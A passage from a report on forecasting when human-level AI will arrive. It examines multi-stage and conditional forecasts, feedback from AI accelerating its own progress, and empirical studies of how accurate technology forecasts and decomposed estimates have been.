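A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is false. The rule is a theorem, and the mistakes come from treating optional steps as necessary or from giving later steps probabilities that ignore the success of earlier ones. This seems right, and it means Yudkowsky went too far in calling the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

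The best-known use of the method for an AI date is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an essay written for a forecasting competition. It lists ten events, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding a severe depression, gives each a chance between 16% and 95%, and multiplies these to get 0.4%. A reader objected that some of the events were strongly correlated, such as cheaper AI and a huge expansion of chip production. The essay had allowed for this by giving the expansion a 46% chance on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. According to the essay, the estimate would otherwise have been much lower.

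The essay's treatment of wars is harder to defend. It gives a 70% chance that no war will derail AI before 2043 and multiplies by this figure. But a war that delayed AI by three years would matter only if AI would otherwise have arrived in the last three years of the period. It is better to treat a possible war as some probability of extra years in the lag than to require that no war derails AI. In this essay the change wouldn't matter much, since the probabilities of the first five events already multiply to about 1%.

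*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how someone can make an event look likely by listing many routes to it, the reverse of the multiple stage fallacy. Suppose there are ten independent routes to AI by some date, each with a 2% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. If a forecaster is uncomfortable going below 7% for any route and so gives each one 7%, she gets 52%.

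Most deferred forecasts have too few steps for the multiple-stage fallacy to do much harm. They more often go wrong because the forecaster doesn't assign a probability to the link between the two technologies, which amounts to treating it as certain.

### When AI speeds up its own anchor

The calculations so far treat the anchor's progress as independent of AI. But AI below human level can make the anchor arrive sooner, as it does in Davidson's model. Human-level AI can't, since it doesn't exist until after the anchor arrives.

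Suppose an anchor needs 20 years of work at today's pace, but AI speeds up the work in proportion to how much of it is complete. If the pace has doubled by the end, the work takes about 14 years. If it has risen fivefold, the work takes about 8. An error in estimating how much AI helps therefore causes an error in the anchor date. AI's help also probably makes the anchor date and the lag more correlated, because weaker AI than expected would delay the anchor and lengthen the lag.

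AI may speed up research mostly once it can do nearly all of the tasks. METR's model assumes that AI does its share of the research tasks almost instantly, so the tasks left to people take up all the time. The research then goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast, where f is the share that AI does. METR put f at between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of between 1.3 and 2 times. At 90% it would be 10 times, and at 99% it would be 100 times, so a few tasks that AI can't do can greatly limit the speed-up. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous models did, largely because the group now expected less speed-up before that point.

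Whether such a feedback loop can keep accelerating by itself depends on its strength. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose that

1. a 1% rise in the efficiency of algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and
2. a 1% rise in AI's capabilities makes researchers improve algorithms 0.8% faster.

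The strength of this loop is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Past discoveries also directly make new ones easier or harder to find. If that effect has an elasticity of 0.3, the total is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress accelerates without any increase in researchers or computing power only if the total is above 1. Growth slows if the total is below 1 and stays steady if it equals 1.

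Small errors in this number can greatly change a forecast date. Suppose algorithms have to become 10,000 times as efficient, the first tenfold gain takes four years, and nothing else changes.

| Total strength | Time for each tenfold gain | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4, 8, 16 and 32 years | 60 years |
| 1.0 | 4 years each | 16 years |
| 1.3 | 4, 2, 1 and half a year | 7.5 years |

A feedback loop can be too weak to matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions the Xerox 914 photocopier, which technically set off a feedback loop in photocopier research that died out almost at once. For AI software, the paper gives a roughly even chance that the loop would accelerate progress. A forecaster who accepts this estimate should expect AI either soon or much later. In the example, an even chance of 7.5 years or 60 years gives an average of about 34 years, but 34 years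 is not likely in either case.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop with Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at 9% per point, though it seemed to be rising. Progress can still speed up below 15%, because companies keep adding researchers and chips.

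*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that looks more favourable to acceleration. The estimate is of the returns to research effort, which measure how much faster software improves as research effort grows. Acceleration requires a figure above 1, and the central estimates for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9. If the figure stayed there and nothing else slowed the work, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But that calculation starts after AI has taken over all of the research. While people still do part of the work, better AI adds less to research effort, so returns above 1 don't guarantee acceleration and the two results are compatible.

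Feedback is also much faster for some anchors than for others. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, but has to wait years for the factories that better hardware needs. Companies that spend their AI revenue on more chips also have to wait for manufacturers to build them. Even software has delays that AI can't easily remove, such as training runs that last three months or more. If we adjust an old forecast for help from AI, we should therefore move the predicted date of a brain scanner forward by less than that of a better algorithm.

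Acceleration can also stop after a short spurt. Suppose training an AI depends on two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI helps improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes a thousand times as efficient, the total computation falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result. They warn that AI could speed up the search for better algorithms without becoming equally good at the rest of the work people do. A forecaster who dated human-level AI from such an acceleration would still need a link between the two and an estimate of the lag.

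## Do conditional and step-by-step forecasts do better in practice?

Whether a deferred forecast beats a direct guess depends on how large the errors in anchor dates, links and lags are. Researchers have measured some of these errors, mostly in fields other than AI. They know most about anchors that follow a measured trend and least about links.

### How far ahead can people extrapolate a trend?

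Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extrapolation by using earlier costs to forecast later ones that were already known. They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each technology, they picked a past year, calculated the average change in cost over the previous five years, and assumed that this change would continue. They repeated this for every possible starting year, forecasting up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

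They assumed that costs fall at a steady average rate, with a random shock each year that later years don't undo. If we measure costs on a logarithmic scale, so that equal percentage changes count equally, then

average squared error ≈ variance of the yearly shocks × (h + h²/m)

where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The h comes from shocks piling up, and the h²/m from misjudging the average rate. For a forecast 20 years ahead based on 5 years of data, the bracket is 20 + 80 = 100. With 20 years of data it is 20 + 20 = 40, and the typical error is about 37% smaller.

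The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. At horizons of more than about 11 years, progress was also slightly slower than forecast, although Farmer and Lafond had much less data that far ahead.

A deferred forecast needs the year when a cost will reach a threshold, and they didn't test predictions of that year. We can estimate the error in the predicted year by dividing the error in the predicted cost by the cost's yearly rate of change. The table does this for a threshold 20 years away, predicted from 20 years of data, and uses their correction for runs of good and bad years.

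| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Standard deviation of the arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 4 years |
| Hard disks | 44% | 5 years |
| Computer memory | 36% | 7 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 8 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | 13 years |

In the earlier scanner example, the deferred forecast beat a direct guess only if the anchor's standard deviation was below 12.7 years. Transistors would easily meet this condition, and solar panels would narrowly miss it.

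A fast trend does not give a much more certain date than a slow one. Farmer and Lafond found that the yearly shocks to a trend grow almost in proportion to its rate of improvement. By their fitted line, the date for a technology that improves ten times as fast as another is only about one and a half times as certain when forecast the same number of years ahead. Fast growth reduces the error in the date that comes from a wrong threshold, but it does little to reduce the error that comes from uncertainty in the trend itself.

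These results probably overstate how well anchors work in general. Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies that hadn't clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known to leave it out, and for several decades experts underestimated US nuclear costs by a factor of about three. The method also requires a record of past costs, which the assembler never had.

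If Moore's law and Wright's law give the same date for an anchor, the forecaster should become only a little more confident in it. Moore's law predicts cost from the date, whereas Wright's law predicts it from the total number of units made so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, and that Wright's law is slightly more accurate.

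### Have forecasts for computing done better than others?

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later had eight experts judge the list, and reported the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The experts judged about 80% of the forecasts for computers and communication to be right, but no more than half in each of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, materials and health. They gave some of their best ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and some of their worst to human hibernation.

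Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's whole list came true, although they had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of it. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He also warns that we can't tell how impressive 45% is, because many of the forecasts were vague and nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were.

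*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a similar gap between fields. It assessed 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated each forecast they knew enough about to judge, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems.

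Kott and Perconti's overall average of 0.76 is not directly comparable with the much lower success rates in a study by Fye and colleagues, because the two studies used different tests. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues counted only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead as successful, compared with 38–39% of those for shorter periods. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by 2020, so one that appeared in 2005 counted in full. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the predicted wait, which for a 20-year forecast means within six years either way. AI forecasts that give a year need to pass the second kind of test.

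Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. They too found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why. Albright suggested that computers had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. That would make computing power a better anchor than brain scanners or assemblers, which the cases in this report also suggest.

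Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Predicting that a fast computer will lead to AI is partly a prediction about effects, although AI is also a technology. Wise also found that expertise made little difference to accuracy, so we can't assume that a chip designer who correctly predicts when the computer will arrive will also be right about what it leads to.

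### When does it help to break an estimate into parts?

Experiments on this question go back at least to Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. They gave 151 people problems either whole or broken into parts, and found that breaking them up helped most when people knew little about the answer. (J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, is not the Armstrong who analysed AI predictions.)

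MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested when the method fails. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and asked some to estimate quantities directly. The others estimated several components, from which the researchers calculated the answer. The table shows the typical factor by which people were wrong on five of the ten problems. A factor of 2 means half or double the right answer.

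| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct estimate | Estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Breaking an estimate into parts improved accuracy for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, though the gain was statistically clear for only three of them. It made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. For the large quantities, the median error fell from a factor of 27 to a factor of 8, which is about a threefold gain. MacGregor and Armstrong describe it as roughly twentyfold because they subtracted one error factor from the other instead of dividing.

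People have little feeling for very large numbers. The 1975 paper misprinted 66.5 million as 66.5 billion, and other researchers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it. Breaking an estimate into parts can avoid such numbers, but it helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The parts were no easier for Argentine immigrants, since people disagreed about each one as much as about the total.

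*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that estimates made by multiplication are especially sensitive to correlated errors. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

For AI, this suggests that breaking the problem up should help most with estimating the threshold. The computation needed to train an AI is an enormous and unfamiliar number, and Cotra estimated it by multiplying smaller numbers. Breaking the problem up should help less with dates, because years are familiar and most people's guesses fall within the next century. The anchor date is often easier to estimate than the date of AI, but there is little reason to think that the lag between them is easier to estimate.

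Results for probabilities are mixed. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions either directly or by judging how likely the answer was with and without a related event. The researchers combined these judgments into estimates that were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. But other researchers found no benefit when untrained people forecast whether several events would all happen. General-knowledge questions are also easier than forecasts, because the answers already exist and people may half remember them.

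### Why do detailed stories seem so likely?

People sometimes judge a story more likely when it includes an extra detail, even though adding a detail can't raise its probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, even though the first group's estimate should have covered a suspension with or without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

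An invasion gives people a reason for the diplomatic break that they might not have thought of themselves, and an anchor can likewise give them a reason to expect AI. "Scanners will map a brain by 2020, and engineers will turn the map into an AI by 2030" may sound more convincing than "there will be AI by 2030", but it describes only one way AI could arrive by then. A forecaster can guard against this by first estimating the chance of AI by any route, then checking that the chance of the detailed story is lower.

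Experienced forecasters make the mistake too. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found that participants often gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their overall ones. Suppose someone gives a disaster a 2% chance overall, but thinks a certain event has a 50% chance and would raise the risk to 10%. Those last two numbers imply at least a 5% chance of disaster, which contradicts the 2%. The survey software checked for such contradictions and asked people to revise their answers.

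### How much could an early event tell us?

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to find events in the near future that would tell forecasters most about a distant outcome. They chose human extinction caused by AI before 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The study didn't forecast AI dates, but it measured what a deferred forecast needs to know, which is how much one event should change our view of another. It went like this:

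1. The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. In about an hour, each described events that would change their estimate of the risk, usually at three dates along one path to extinction.
2. A team turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of theirs was among the most valuable.
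3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick judgements, along with those of colleagues standing in for the experts, to shorten the list.
4. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each.
5. The researchers compared the results with popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

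They rated a question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that its answer would remove on average. Suppose she gives an outcome a 10% chance, and an event with a 20% chance of happening would raise it to 30%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If uncertainty is measured by entropy, a standard measure, learning whether the event happened would remove about 14% of her uncertainty on average. If the event had only a 1% chance, this would fall to about 0.5%, since she would probably learn only that something unlikely hadn't happened.

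The forecaster in the previous section gave her anchor a 60% chance of arriving, and gave AI a 50% chance if the anchor arrived and a 40% chance if it didn't. By this measure, learning whether the anchor arrived would remove only 0.7% of her uncertainty about AI. If her two chances for AI were 90% and 10% instead, it would remove 52%.

| Event | Share of uncertainty removed (superforecasters' average) |
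|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.3% |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, their savings or other basic services | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% |
| A computer wins Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Somebody emulates a human brain | 0.23% |
| AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |

Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones with similar dates. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference could have been due to chance. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that people who use forecasting sites don't choose questions for how informative they are, so it isn't surprising that a deliberate search did better.

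The last three events in the table resemble the milestones in AI forecasts, and the superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing about extinction from them. They thought a win for Kurzweil would multiply the risk by only about 1.1. They could still learn a lot from a win about when human-level AI will arrive. They put the risk of extinction at only 0.25% on average, and may have thought that even very capable AI would be safe.

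The experts put the risk at about 17%. They expected events by 2030 to remove 0.6% of their uncertainty on average, and events by 2050 or 2070 to remove 5.9%. There were eight superforecasters and eleven experts, so one person's opinion could change the ranking of the questions. The uncertainty figures also describe how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody knows whether those expectations are right.

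### Why are conditional forecasts hard to score?

Nobody can check a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes a question about how much less computing power a dollar would buy if China invaded Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. One version is conditional on an invasion in 2025, which didn't happen.

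Several of the links in this report are untested because nobody has built an assembler or emulated a human brain. Almost everything we know about links comes from computing, and we can't assume that links from other technologies would have performed similarly.

Asking for two probabilities, one with the anchor and one without it, solves part of the problem, because we can always score one of them. But a single result is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gave AI a 70% chance with the anchor, and the anchor arrived but AI didn't, she may have been wrong or just unlucky. To tell which, we would need many similar forecasts whose conditions came true. If each condition had a 10% chance, it would take about 200 forecasts to get 20 we could score.

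People may also interpret the same condition differently. *AI safety forecasting questions* discusses a question about how a model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power would behave, assuming a typical scenario for safety research and regulation. Each forecaster would have a different typical scenario in mind, so comparing their numbers wouldn't reliably show whether they agree about the world. The list's alternative is to have each forecaster average over all scenarios, which makes the question clearer but harder to answer.

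An accurate conditional probability may not measure a causal effect. Suppose a boom in computing has a 50% chance. With the boom, there is an 80% chance of a brain scanner and a 60% chance of AI. Without it, each has a 20% chance. The scanner has no effect on AI, but AI has a 52% chance if the scanner arrives and 28% if it doesn't, because a scanner is a sign of a boom. If a government paid for a scanner to get AI sooner, the overall chance of AI would still be 40%.

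McCaslin and colleagues allowed links of this kind, since a warning sign can be useful without causing anything. The Taiwan question needs a causal answer, because it asks how an invasion would change prices. Even if China invaded, nobody could observe what prices would have been without the invasion.

### Do forecasters change the AI date when the anchor slips?

Political experts often don't change their minds as much as their own earlier answers require. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts how likely various outcomes were if their own view of a situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. These answers implied how much confidence the experts should lose in their own view if events went against it. When that happened, they mostly lost less than that. Some said they had only got the timing wrong, an excuse always available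 to someone who predicts a technology.

Forecasters who revise often seem to be more accurate. In a large tournament on world politics, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that the best forecasters tended to make frequent, small changes to their forecasts. But careful people may revise more often, so this doesn't show that revising made them accurate. These questions also usually closed within a year or so, so forecasters got feedback much faster than they would when predicting an AI date.

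It is also hard to guess which evidence will change someone else's mind. McCaslin and colleagues had people who knew the experts well rate questions on their behalf, but these stand-ins' ratings were a poor guide to the experts' own. One question about 2030 ranked second among the experts, even though it had been chosen at random from those that both the stand-ins and the superforecasters had rated in the bottom half.

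The Forecasting Research Institute has proposed asking its participants again from 2030, to see whether they have changed their estimates as they said they would. It could start sooner with just one of the 75 questions, which has a 2026 deadline. The answer to that question is yes if at least two of three things have happened, such as at least three apps written entirely by AI being in commercial use. The expert who suggested the event behind this question also said how it would change their estimate of the risk.

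A similar test for AI dates would need forecasters to say in advance how far a delay to the anchor would shift their AI dates. The forecasters in this report rarely did, so their later dates are hard to interpret. Moravec's AI dates became later when his hardware dates did, as his method required, but Kurzweil kept his date of 2029 when brain scanning fell behind. He may have ignored the delay or decided that AI no longer depended on brain scanning.
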